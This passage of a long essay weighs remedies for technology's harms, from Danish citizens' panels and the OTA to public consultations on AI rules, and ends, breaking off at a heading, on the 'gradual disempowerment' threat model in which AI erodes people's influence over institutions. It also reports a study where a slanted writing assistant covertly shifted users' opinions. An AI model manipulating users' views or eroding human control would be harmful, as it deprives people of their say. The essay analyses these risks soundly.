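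Defenders can also point out that panels are hard to control. French organisers and campaigners had worried that someone would manipulate the citizens. Instead, the panel interrupted its teachers and made the experts return to points they had skipped, and the newspaper *Libération* called its members discourteous. In 2003 a Danish panel similarly challenged economists who put a price on environmental damage. Blok (2007) reports in *Experts on public trial* that the citizens pushed the economists into justifying the value judgements behind their methods, which the economists did not do very well.

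Sclove has a simpler answer to politicians who fear that panels will take over their authority. He says members of Congress listen to lobbyists every day without feeling they have lost power, so they can safely listen to well-informed citizens too. This is reassuring, but it concedes much of the critics' case, because a lobbyist can offer campaign money or threaten to move a factory, while 15 citizens have only their report and mostly return to their jobs the next day.

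Horst and Irwin think it is a mistake to judge the panels only by their effect on policy. They argue that by holding these conferences, Danes acted out their idea of themselves as a people who settle questions together. They may be right, and this helps explain why foreigners admired the conferences so much. But someone who objects to a new technology wants to know whether the panel can stop it, and if it can't, taking part in a national tradition does little to make up for that.

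### Where the panel sits in the political system

The same procedure served different purposes in different countries. Dryzek and Tucker (2008), in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They found that Denmark, whose government seeks out a wide range of groups, used its panel to integrate citizens' views into policymaking. The French state, which normally excludes such groups, used its panel to manage a problem. In the United States, where groups are free to press their case but the government does little to invite them in, the panel served as advocacy.

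The American pattern has much to do with who paid for the exercises. Sclove counts at least 16 American versions of European citizens' exercises between 1997 and 2010. Universities organised nearly all of them as research or demonstrations, and most had no link to decision-makers. In 2006, for example, 15 Bostonians considered programmes that measure industrial chemicals in people's bodies. They proposed using the results to encourage cleaner chemistry, an idea that researchers judged new and important. No agency was waiting for their report, so the organisers had to take it to conferences and officials themselves, though California did use it in workshops on designing its own monitoring programme.

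The Danish Board could put a report in front of politicians who expected it and had a related decision coming up. But a citizens' panel that depends on its place in the political system is vulnerable when that system changes, as the Board discovered.

### How Denmark abolished its Board

The Board first came close to abolition in 2002. In his New Year speech the new conservative-liberal prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked state-approved "arbiters of taste" and said that experts threatened to stifle free popular debate. Three weeks later the government published a list of committees to close that included the Board. The Board's purpose was to let ordinary people question experts, but its own staff were experts in running debates, so Danish distrust of elites could extend to them too. The Board survived with less money and held its last consensus conferences in 2005.

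In November 2011 the government and its allies in parliament decided to end the Board's funding in the 2012 budget. EPTA (2011), the network of European parliaments' technology assessment offices, protested unsuccessfully in an open letter to the Danish parliament. The directors who signed it called the Board a world-class partner and noted that it was leading a €5.4 million European project to set up similar offices in other countries.

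A government led by Social Democrats was in office by then. This is a problem for Winner's 2020 suggestion that technology assessment had flourished in Europe because social democracy gave it a firmer foundation. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* offers a different explanation, which is that Danish politics had split into two hostile blocs, and members of parliament who rarely worked across that divide had less use for independent advice. Requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen sharply in the previous five years.

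The Board's work passed to a private, non-profit foundation on 20 June 2012. The foundation had to find its own income from towns, government agencies, the European Union and other clients, and expected to turn over about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) a year. It still operates, now as Democracy X, and helped run a citizens' assembly on climate policy for the Danish government in 2020 and 2021. But a foundation that depends on commissions has to find someone to pay for its studies, while a public body with its own budget can study subjects that nobody powerful wants to hear about.

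The Danish Board's counterparts have had mixed fortunes. The director of the Flemish parliament's institute signed the 2011 letter, and the parliament closed the institute at the end of 2012. Offices in Germany, Britain and the Netherlands have lasted much longer than the Danish Board did. They mostly supply politicians with expert analysis, which is closer to the OTA's work than to a consensus conference.

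### A network that didn't need Congress

After attempts to revive the OTA failed, Sclove decided not to wait for Congress. He argued that a new congressional office would take few risks because of what had happened to the old one. In 2010 he proposed a national network of universities, science museums and policy institutes, called Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST). Universities would develop and evaluate the methods, museums would host the public, and an institute in Washington would take the results to officials. The network could serve any branch of government and choose its own subjects.

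He could cite two recent trials of the approach. By his figures, it costs less per person when people meet briefly and near home.

| Exercise | Participants | Time | Total cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical European consensus conference | 16 | 7 to 8 days | $290,000 | $18,000 |
| US forum on technologies to enhance human abilities (2008) | 74 | 6 days in person, plus 9 online sessions | $500,000 | $6,700 |
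| World Wide Views on Global Warming (2009) | 4,000 in 38 countries | 1 day | $3.5 million | $900 |

Neither trial had much visible effect on decisions. The American forum may have influenced a clause on public deliberation in a 2009 Senate bill that did not become law. In World Wide Views, which the Danish Board coordinated, 89% of participants wanted rich countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 to 40% from 1990 levels by 2020. Organisers handed the results to several governments before the Copenhagen climate summit, which ended without binding targets.

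ECAST did get started, and it found a client with a decision still to make, which most earlier American panels had lacked. In 2014 it held forums in Phoenix and Boston for NASA, which was deciding whether to capture a whole small asteroid or pick a boulder off a larger one. NASA chose the boulder in 2015, explaining that this would develop more of the technology needed to reach Mars, so it is hard to say how much the forums influenced the choice. The government cancelled the mission in 2017. ECAST has since worked on other subjects, including driverless cars, but it has to persuade each agency to listen and has never had the regular audience in Congress that the OTA had.

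### A council in every district

In the 1970s Winner thought technology assessment was too tame. But in July 2020, when he accepted a prize from the Society for Social Studies of Science, he mourned the OTA and asked the Democratic Party to bring it back. He told his audience that it was "never especially consequential," but he regretted losing a public institution that had treated the direction of technology as a proper subject for politics and might one day have let citizens take part.

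Winner therefore wanted more than the old office. He proposed citizens' councils in all 435 congressional districts, perhaps with randomly selected members, to do research and organise public debates about technological change. A year later, with Joe Biden in the White House and Democrats narrowly in control of Congress, he wrote that his hopes seemed "more remote than ever." Congress has not created the councils.

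Winner did not estimate the cost, but Sclove's figures allow a rough estimate. If each council had 24 members and met for one day at the World Wide Views price of $900 a person, a single round would cost about $9.4 million. A full consensus conference in every district, at Sclove's lowest American estimate of $400,000, would cost $174 million, more than five times the OTA's annual budget. The actual cost of the conferences should be lower, because Sclove's estimate includes bringing people together from across the country.

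A member of Congress can easily dismiss a national panel of 15 strangers from other states. Under Winner's proposal, the member would have to take more care, because the group would be made up of local voters whose report had appeared in the local paper. The member could still ignore them, since the proposal does not require anyone in Congress to reply.

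## Has public deliberation changed how AI is built or governed?

The councils Winner proposed have not been set up, but since 2023 governments, universities and AI companies have asked thousands of people how AI should behave. These exercises were not binding, but they have changed a few company rules and probably helped one law pass sooner.

Public deliberations are easier to compare on a four-step scale. People are *informed* when they learn about a technology but nobody in charge has asked for their opinion. They are *consulted* when those in charge ask but remain free to ignore the reply. They are *answered* when those in charge respond publicly, by acting on the advice or explaining why they won't. They are *able to bind* those in charge when the decision is theirs.

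| Exercise | Who took part | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution (2023) | 1,002 US adults | Consulted |
| Taiwan's assembly on online fraud (2024) | 447 residents | Answered |
| Belgium's panel on AI (2024) | 60 residents | Consulted |
| OpenAI's survey on its rules for models (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Answered |
| Stanford's poll on Colorado's AI law (2025) | 202 people across the US and 52 in Colorado | Informed |
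| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents (2025) | 503 people in the US and India | Consulted |
| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland (2025) | 40 residents | Informed |

### What governments did

Taiwan got the quickest result. In March 2024 its digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and picked 447 volunteers who together resembled the population. They spent a day in small online groups discussing false information and fraud, including scam adverts with AI-made likenesses of famous people. They wanted platforms to check who was paying for adverts, and in July parliament passed a law requiring this. Tang credits the assembly, but fraud was already a major political issue, and a 2023 law had set similar rules for investment adverts. The assembly probably widened and sped up a policy the government already favoured.

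Belgium's panel met when little about the EU's AI Act was left to decide. Its 60 members, chosen by lot, met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council. Negotiators had agreed on the Act the previous December, and the European Parliament approved it between the panel's first and second weekends.

Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the sessions, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the organisers introduced AI through demonstrations that resembled a trade show. The panel's conclusions largely matched existing EU policy, which favoured more investment and partnerships with companies. Petit and Oleart accept that citizens may agree with a policy, but they object that technology companies had lobbied heavily to shape this one and that the panel made it look like the public's choice. They can't prove that the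 briefing produced the agreement, since nobody ran a second panel with different speakers. But the timing alone meant that the citizens could hardly affect the Act.

Ireland would be a better test, because its earlier assemblies on marriage and abortion led to referendums that changed the constitution. According to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, a parliamentary committee included a citizens' assembly on AI among its 85 recommendations. The committee was still asking for one in June 2026, according to its vice chair in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Britain, someone petitioned for an assembly whose recommendations the government would have to enact. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* records that the petition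 closed in September 2025 with 85 of the 10,000 signatures needed for a government reply.

Universities have organized public deliberations on their own. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals drawn up by the Swiss assembly and a survey of 734 residents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares control groups with people who had discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions. Such work can show what people think after discussing a subject, but a university can't commit a government to reply.

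More often, governments simply invite written comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares Australia, Colombia and the United States and finds that in each country, fewer than 1% of the population took part and officials did little to respond.

The most important American decisions of 2026 involved no panel. In September, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. It provided for neither of two measures that majorities of Americans wanted in a poll cited by Austin (2026) in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*: immediate federal regulation (57%) and a pause in AI development and data-centre construction (63%).

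### What companies did

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public draft one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited a sample matching the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because they had given poor data in trials.

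Participants voted on short statements through an online tool called Polis and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they judged irrelevant.

Polis then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. The researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. For example, if two thirds of the voters are in the larger group, a statement supported by 95% of that group and 60% of the smaller one has 83% support overall, but it scores 0.57 and fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule. The formula does stop a large group from overriding a reluctant smaller one,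 but it doesn't protect a minority scattered across both.

About half the ideas in the public's 75 principles matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and access for disabled people. The researchers trained two test models that differed only in which set of principles they used. The two models did equally well at mathematics and language, and the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with Anthropic's principles declined to answer, while the public's model explained why scientists think it was real.

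When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added only one principle from the experiment, on respecting disability rights. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that the document leaves Anthropic in charge and makes questions that legislatures should decide look settled.

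Anthropic now consults far more people, mostly through surveys. In late 2025 it surveyed 51,993 Americans. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the company described dozens of in-person focus groups, asked the public to send in questions and promised to report what it did about them.

In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to experiment with ways of collecting public opinion. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that people recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, and that opinions often changed from one day to the next. One team still found agreement on divisive subjects, producing guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported. OpenAI then formed a team to build public input into its models.

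OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which participants ranked four possible replies to each of several difficult prompts. An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In making these decisions, they considered dangers that participants had not been asked about, such as large-scale political persuasion.

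OpenAI gave public reasons for these choices, which is more than most governments have done. But it chose the prompts, judged the proposals, and did not check the final wording with the participants. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company rewrote the Spec around five values in October 2026. OpenAI does not have to consult anyone before it rewrites the Spec again.

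Stanford ran the Industry-Wide Forum in November 2025 with representative samples from both countries, and Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were happy for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to do low-risk jobs. They were warier about medical and financial tasks, but became more willing if the user had to approve each action before it was final. Meta welcomed these findings in its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* but did not name any product it had changed. Stanford planned a second forum for 2026 with more companies.

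All these companies asked how their products should behave, but none asked whether to build a more capable model or when to release it. Winner thought such decisions usually mattered more than any later rules about use.

### Can a panel keep up?

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 5.7 times during a nine-month deliberation. If AI could do an eight-hour task when the organisers chose the question, it could do a 45-hour one by the time the panel reported.

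| Time from planning to report | Growth in task length, if the trend continues |
|---|---|
| Three months | 1.8 times |
| Six months (the French conference on modified maize) | 3.2 times |
| Nine months | 5.7 times |
| One year (roughly what the Danish Board considered necessary) | 10 times |
| Two years (a typical OTA study) | About 100 times |

As AI takes on longer tasks, the questions that matter can change, though a panel's earlier advice does not automatically go out of date. One participant in Anthropic's experiment proposed that AI should report illegal activity. The researchers removed the statement as irrelevant because their chatbot could not report anything. An agent that can send emails could make such a report, so a panel today would need to discuss the proposal.

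Panels can partly avoid this problem by concentrating on values and limits. In 1989 a Danish panel worried about employers using genetic tests to choose staff. Such tests are now much cheaper, but the question of whether employers should see the results has hardly changed. Other judgements depend on what the technology can do. People who want to approve an AI agent's payments today might not bother if the agent stopped making mistakes, or might insist on approval more firmly if the agent learned to hide them. The participants in OpenAI's grant programme seem to have understood this, since about 85% supported a clause saying that policies should be updated regularly.

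A permanent panel could do the updating, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends one for Britain. The German-speaking region of Belgium, with about 80,000 people, has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. The council chooses subjects for citizens' assemblies, and the regional parliament must discuss the assemblies' recommendations and explain any rejection. A similar rule would guarantee a response to a panel on AI. Some exercises on AI have received responses, but without such a guarantee. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* announced that the project's Global Dialogues, which gather opinions on AI around the world, would become permanent in 2026. It lists the British and American AI safety institutes among the users of the results, but they don't have to respond.

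AI can also shorten the discussion itself. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) argues that AI could change the economics of collective action, which have always limited how many people can deliberate together. Taiwan's assembly used an online platform with an automated moderator and finished in a day. Its law followed in under four months, about as long as one doubling takes at the current rate.

Political action usually takes longer than summarising a panel's opinions. In 1998 the French panel asked for modified crops to be traceable, but the EU did not require this until 2003. Summarising the panel's opinions faster would have shortened those five years by only a few days.

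### Who runs the mediator?

There is good evidence that AI can help people agree. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, using a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion, the AI drafted a group statement, and the AI revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions moved closer together. The revised statements also took account of criticism from the minority.

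But a tool that helps people express themselves can also change what they think. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write on whether social media was good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey afterwards, and most did not notice the slant.

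Even when nobody intends a slant, the choice of model can affect a summary. OpenAI found that its automated analysis could give different results with a different underlying model. A human researcher recognised that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated analysis missed this. A Filipino team in the grant programme found that speech recognition worked poorly in Tagalog and other local languages, so speakers of those languages risk having less influence on a summary.

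Human organisers can also steer a panel, as Le Déaut did in France by choosing the themes in advance. Anthropic's researchers wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them based on ideas in the company's own constitution. Huang and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, because participants soon added hundreds more. An AI mediator may well be fairer than a particular person. The greater danger is that many panels will use the same company's model, so any slant in it would affect all of them, including panels set up to advise on regulating that company.

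Organisers can guard against this by publishing what people said, repeating the analysis with another company's model, and letting participants vote on the final text. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their data. One of OpenAI's grant teams found that people still saw an AI-assisted process as legitimate when it included human steps such as a final vote.

### An assembly to slow AI down

Some advocates want an assembly to help set the pace of AI instead of trying to keep up with it. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag but will settle for a hare if the others seem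 likely to leave. Each company and country, they argue, would likewise rather slow down together than race, but races because it doesn't trust its rivals to slow down. This picture is more hopeful than one in which each would gain by racing whatever the others did.

Landemore and Tang think companies and governments need inspections and a witness that all of them trust. Evaluators hired by the companies can't reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang want an independent assembly. But its members would still depend on inspectors for the facts, and the companies and governments control access to the computers.

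The comparison also depends on governments preferring a shared slowdown to winning. Austin quotes an official at the US Federal Trade Commission as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely," using the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. If other officials agree, better assurances won't persuade them to slow down. Somebody would have to restrain the companies by law. The EU can do this by restricting a model's access to its market, but no citizens' panel can order it to.

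## Why did most of these remedies gain so little ground?

The table lists the largest trial of each remedy, or the closest equivalent. Few of the people involved were following the critic who proposed the remedy. The Amish church, for example, is about 260 years older than Ellul's *La technique*.

| Remedy | Largest trial | How long it lasted | What ended or limited it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
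| Democratic technics | Lucas Plan and the London workshops it inspired | 1976 to 1986 | Managers refused the plan; the government abolished the council behind the workshops | Design methods that involve users |
| Limits on tools | 30 km/h zones | Since the 1980s | Drivers speed up again at the edge of the zone | The zones |
| Convivial tools | Free software | Since 1983 | Computing moved to company servers | Linux |
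| Appropriate technology | American public offices and grants | About 1976 to 1983 | Hostile governments, cheap oil, unreliable devices | An advice service for farmers |
| Epistemological Luddism | Paid experiments in giving up Facebook or AI | A few weeks at a time | Volunteers stopped while most people around them carried on | New experiments of the same kind |
| Personal non-conformism | Amish church districts | Since 1693 | Few outsiders would accept the discipline | The districts, which are growing |
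| Participatory technology assessment | Danish consensus conferences | 1987 to 2005 | Budget cuts, then the closure of the Board | A foundation that lives on commissions |

Only the speed zones, free software and the Amish districts are still at full strength, and none of them needs a yearly grant from a national government.

### Who could say no

Winner thought advocates of appropriate technology had ignored the companies and agencies in their way. Similar opposition can explain many of the other failures, since people who gained from the existing systems had the power to block the alternatives.

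This fits the Lucas Plan best. Managers, union officials and ministers could each stop the plan by declining to deal with the stewards who wrote it, and they did. The stewards had more success at blocking job cuts and closures. According to Science for the People's *The Lucas Plan*, the campaign raised morale and won public support, which helped them defeat repeated attempts to cut jobs and close factories. That is the surviving stewards' own view, but it is plausible, because a strike can stop a closure more easily than it can make a company build dialysis machines.

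Mike Cooley, one of their leaders, went on to work for the Greater London Council. It funded community workshops called Technology Networks, where Londoners could use machinery and get help building prototypes. Smith reports that the energy network soon found that ways of keeping a flat warm already existed, but nobody with enough money had committed to installing them. Its staff turned to surveying homes and campaigning for a "right to warmth".

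Powerful opponents don't always win. In 2001 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, called Linux a cancer, but programmers could copy it without his permission. Other remedies failed to spread even though they met little opposition. Opposition explains the failure of Winner's own remedy least well, since a week without a phone requires nobody's consent and costs the phone company very little. But people have rarely shut off a technology to learn from its absence, except in classrooms and paid experiments.

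A movement with little power can rely on a friendly government, but only while that government lasts. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the Greater London Council in 1986, and the workshops that carried on had to behave more like businesses. The American case is less clear because official support and the price of oil fell together. Winner also recalled that within months of Reagan taking office, appropriate technology had vanished from conferences, news reports and paperbacks. Reagan controlled none of these, so the movement had evidently lost public interest as well as government grants.

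Denmark doesn't fit this explanation well. According to EPTA, members of parliament generally valued the Board of Technology's work, yet a government led by Social Democrats ended its funding.

### Did people want the alternatives?

Adopting a remedy alone can put people at a competitive disadvantage. Personal refusal is the best example, since the students on TikTok had much more to lose by leaving alone than by leaving together. Likewise, a company that took Mumford's advice and accepted lower output could have lost customers to one that didn't.

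This explanation fits appropriate technology least well. A farmer with a treadle pump could grow vegetables in the dry season whether or not the neighbours had one. If anything, the first buyer did better, because fewer people were selling vegetables.

Another reason may be that most people preferred what industry was already selling. That explains the personal computer well, because most buyers chose machines that were easy to use over machines they could take apart. But it can't explain those TikTok users, most of whom would have paid to be rid of an app they were using.

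Bursztyn and colleagues found similar attitudes toward other goods. Among people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex for themselves, 44% would prefer a world without such brands. Among iPhone owners, 91% would prefer Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and the iPhone owners may not have considered that phones might then improve more slowly. Still, some people evidently buy products that they would prefer nobody sold.

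People can also change their minds after trying an alternative. Before a seven-month trial in 2006, most Stockholm residents opposed a charge for driving into the city centre. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and a narrow majority of the city's voters then chose to keep the charge.

### Were the proposals any good?

Many of the proposals were vague or didn't work. Mumford never explained how people would live after walking out of the system. Appropriate technology fits this explanation best, because its American demonstration sites were full of broken windmills. But making a new device reliable takes years of steady funding, so some of the technical failures happened because the projects had no powerful backers. Danish turbine builders also started small, but they had a government test station.

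Denmark closed the Danish Board of Technology even though the organisers of its consensus conference had worked out every step and people in many other countries had copied the format. Poor design therefore can't explain what happened to the conference.

Winner partly blamed the critics' own thinking. He wrote in 1986 that generations of them had been eloquent about industrial society but had shown "a poverty of practice." They traced its ills to causes so deep that nobody could do anything about them, such as human aggressiveness, the machine mentality or even the second law of thermodynamics.

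Winner had already judged the remedies of his own day in "Frankenstein's Problem," the last chapter of *Autonomous Technology*. Paul Goodman wanted people to apply moral standards to technology. The anarchist Murray Bookchin outlined a technology of liberation, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse rediscovered utopian thinking, and Ellul called on the defiant individual. Winner granted that each offered something, but wrote that their solutions "seem trivial" beside "the magnitude of what is to be overcome."

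He was about as critical of his own rules, which were that ordinary people should be able to understand a technology, that it should be easy to change, and that designs that make people less dependent should count as better. After setting them out, he wondered whether his only innovation had been to use his hat as a megaphone.

The verdict is harsh, because any first step looks trivial compared with the whole of industrial civilisation. Seat belt laws look trivial by that standard too, yet they have saved a great many lives.

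The complaint about sweeping diagnoses fits Ellul best, because he distrusted any government that set out to master technique, which left a political movement little to aim for. Marcuse had a similar difficulty, since he expected technology to change direction only after a historical break with the existing society. But Illich's diagnosis was nearly as sweeping, and he still proposed a remedy as specific as a speed limit in miles per hour. The complaint fits Winner himself least, because his diagnosis was the most guarded of the five and very few people have adopted his remedy.

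### Too many causes, too few cases

The best explanation is that the remedies' advocates lacked power, in the sense that they needed consent or money from people who did not want to give it. The Lucas stewards needed their managers to agree to build the products, and the Danish Board needed parliament to fund it. By contrast, Amish districts, Linux programmers and town councils could largely act on their own authority.

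This ranking is tentative because seven cases are too few to separate six explanations, especially when the causes occurred so close together. Reagan's election, Thatcher's victories over the unions and the fall in oil prices all came within about seven years. The trials weren't independent either, since the Lucas stewards inspired the London workshops and influenced the Scandinavian designers.

There is also no control group, such as a second Britain in which Labour stayed in office through the 1980s. Danish and British wind power make a useful comparison, but Denmark had several advantages at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Historians also write mostly about attempts that became famous. Villages that quietly kept their own mills running, or tried to and gave up after a month, may have left no record.

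### The case for ordinary regulation

These explanations mostly assume that the critics had found a real problem. The critics' opponents can reply that the remedies failed because nobody needed them. On this view, technologies cause particular harms, which legislators, courts and customers correct one at a time.

Clean-air regulation is strong evidence for this. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* (2011) projected that the changes would prevent more than 230,000 early deaths in 2020. The agency put that year's benefits at almost $2 trillion and the costs at $65 billion. It was judging its own programme, and about 85% of the benefits came from valuing the lives saved at roughly $7 million each. But if each life were valued at a tenth of that, the benefits would still be about seven times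 the costs.

Customers also corrected some faults. American carmakers recalled 45.7 million cars between 1966 and early 1975. The designers Victor Papanek and James Hennessey, whom Winner discusses, saw such failures as a reason to invent a different kind of product. Many buyers chose Japanese cars instead, and American cars improved.

Drug approval goes further, because a company must get permission before selling a new medicine. Congress began requiring proof of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people. Since 1962 manufacturers have also had to prove that their drugs work. Regulators then reviewed more than 3,400 products approved under the old rules and found about 1,000 of them ineffective. Winner wanted society to make its crucial choices when each technology first appears, and ordinary legislation comes close to that for drugs.

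Patients have gained some influence over drug approval too. In 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental treatments. Within a few years, some of the activists sat on committees that helped plan clinical trials.

Regulation can also outlast a government that opposes it. In 2024 the EPA lowered the national limit on soot by a quarter, and the Trump administration later asked a federal court to cancel the change. The court refused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court rejected the argument that the agency had lacked the power to act.

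The Office of Technology Assessment and the Danish Board were also created by law, but politicians could close both just by cutting their funding. The Clean Air Act imposes duties on polluters and the government, and it lets citizens sue to enforce many of those duties.

Even so, a determined government can undo a lot. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for limiting vehicle emissions. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton 2026), a commentary hostile to the challengers, reports that some 20 states and several large cities were contesting the decision in August.

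Companies can also gain influence over their regulators, as Winner warned. In 1995 the Food and Drug Administration approved the painkiller OxyContin with a label suggesting that its slow release made abuse less likely. The official who oversaw the review later took a job with the manufacturer.

### What regulators don't count

Regulation has achieved more than any of the critics' remedies, but mostly in reducing harms that people can count. American road deaths per mile fell by more than three quarters between 1966 and 2024, and exhaust became far cleaner. Over the same period, Americans came to drive about twice as far per person, partly because they chose to travel more as they grew richer. But if the critics' complaint was that people had to drive, making cars safer did nothing to address it.

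Winner thought public debate had little room for such complaints. In *Techne and Politeia*, he recalls colleagues who were studying electronic payments and expected these payments to threaten privacy and shift power from small banks to large ones. When they asked him how to make scholars and officials take notice, he advised them to show that electronic money causes cancer in laboratory animals.

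Speed limits did so well partly because campaigners could argue that they would save children's lives. Traffic killed more than 400 Dutch children in 1971, and the parents who then campaigned for safer streets called their group Stop de Kindermoord, or "stop the child murder". Illich's complaint that fast traffic wastes time and divides neighbours would probably have persuaded far fewer politicians.

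The success of regulation therefore doesn't disprove the critics' diagnosis, but it does show that they underestimated ordinary politics. Politics could make companies redesign their products and wait for permission to sell medicines.

### Did the critics win indirectly?

Winner thought that appropriate technology had "succeeded admirably" in one respect, which was getting engineers and officials to think about sustainability and human scale as well as cost. Since 1970 American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and most countries now have similar rules.

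The five critics can't take much credit for the American law. Congress passed it in 1969, before Illich, Schumacher and Winner had published their main books on technology. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a biologist's warning about pesticides, probably did more to create the public pressure for it. The law also leaves the final choice with the agency, which can describe in detail the damage a road will do and still build it. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action."

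The practical work sometimes spread further than the arguments. In the 1970s a Friends of the Earth group in Durham, England, used job-creation grants to train unemployed people to insulate pensioners' homes. Groups elsewhere did the same, and the idea grew into a lasting government programme. This made many homes warmer but did not change who ran the energy system.

Ideas could also lose their original purpose as they were promoted. Amory Lovins believed that large energy systems concentrated power, and he said openly that this mattered more than cost, but he was careful to add that small-scale energy was also cheaper. Winner asked what Lovins would have done if it had been more expensive. He compared such arguments to a Trojan horse whose soldiers stay inside until they suffocate. The later history of solar power supports Winner's point to some extent, because solar succeeded on price,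 which often favours large solar farms over rooftop panels.

Factories provide the best evidence that indirect influence can give people some control. In the 1980s many engineers expected a central computer to run factory machines. Smith reports that researchers linked to the Lucas campaign helped promote machine tools that workers could program themselves instead. Companies had their own reason to adopt these tools, since they wanted to switch quickly between products. Workers gained some say over how they did their jobs, but managers still decided what the factory made.

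## What does this record suggest for keeping human influence over AI-run systems?

The Lucas stewards could help stop factory closures because the company still needed their members' work. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued that ordinary people have much of their influence because they are needed in this way. The researchers feared that AI would end that need without anyone intending it.

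### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues described how humans could gradually lose influence even if no AI tried to take over. Many other warnings about AI concern terrorists who misuse it or a system that suddenly seizes power.

People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, shop or go to court, but also just by taking part in them. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. It also relies on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order they find monstrous. Companies need workers and customers. Customs and beliefs need people to pass them on, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out.

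AI could weaken all of these links. If software does most of the work, the government will tax the software's owners instead of wages. If AI also runs the tax office and much of the police, fewer officials can refuse an order. Citizens could still vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring them between elections. Each step can look sensible to the person who takes it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that companies may have to replace staff they would prefer to keep because their competitors have.

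States that depend on oil revenue give some idea of the result. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that taxes AI with the governments of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, which depend less on their citizens' work. Its claim that most of those citizens live in abject poverty goes too far, since Saudi Arabia and Oman provide many of theirs with public jobs and subsidies. But Saudis and Omanis have little say over their governments, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway also has plenty of oil and is still a democracy, but it had strong parties and unions long before it found oil in 1969.

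David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people who lived on a state income might feel forced to become full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger payment would be their only way to get richer.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that definition, a government office can hand most of its decisions to AI without permanently disempowering anyone, as long as it can still take those decisions back.

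### What Kulveit and colleagues proposed

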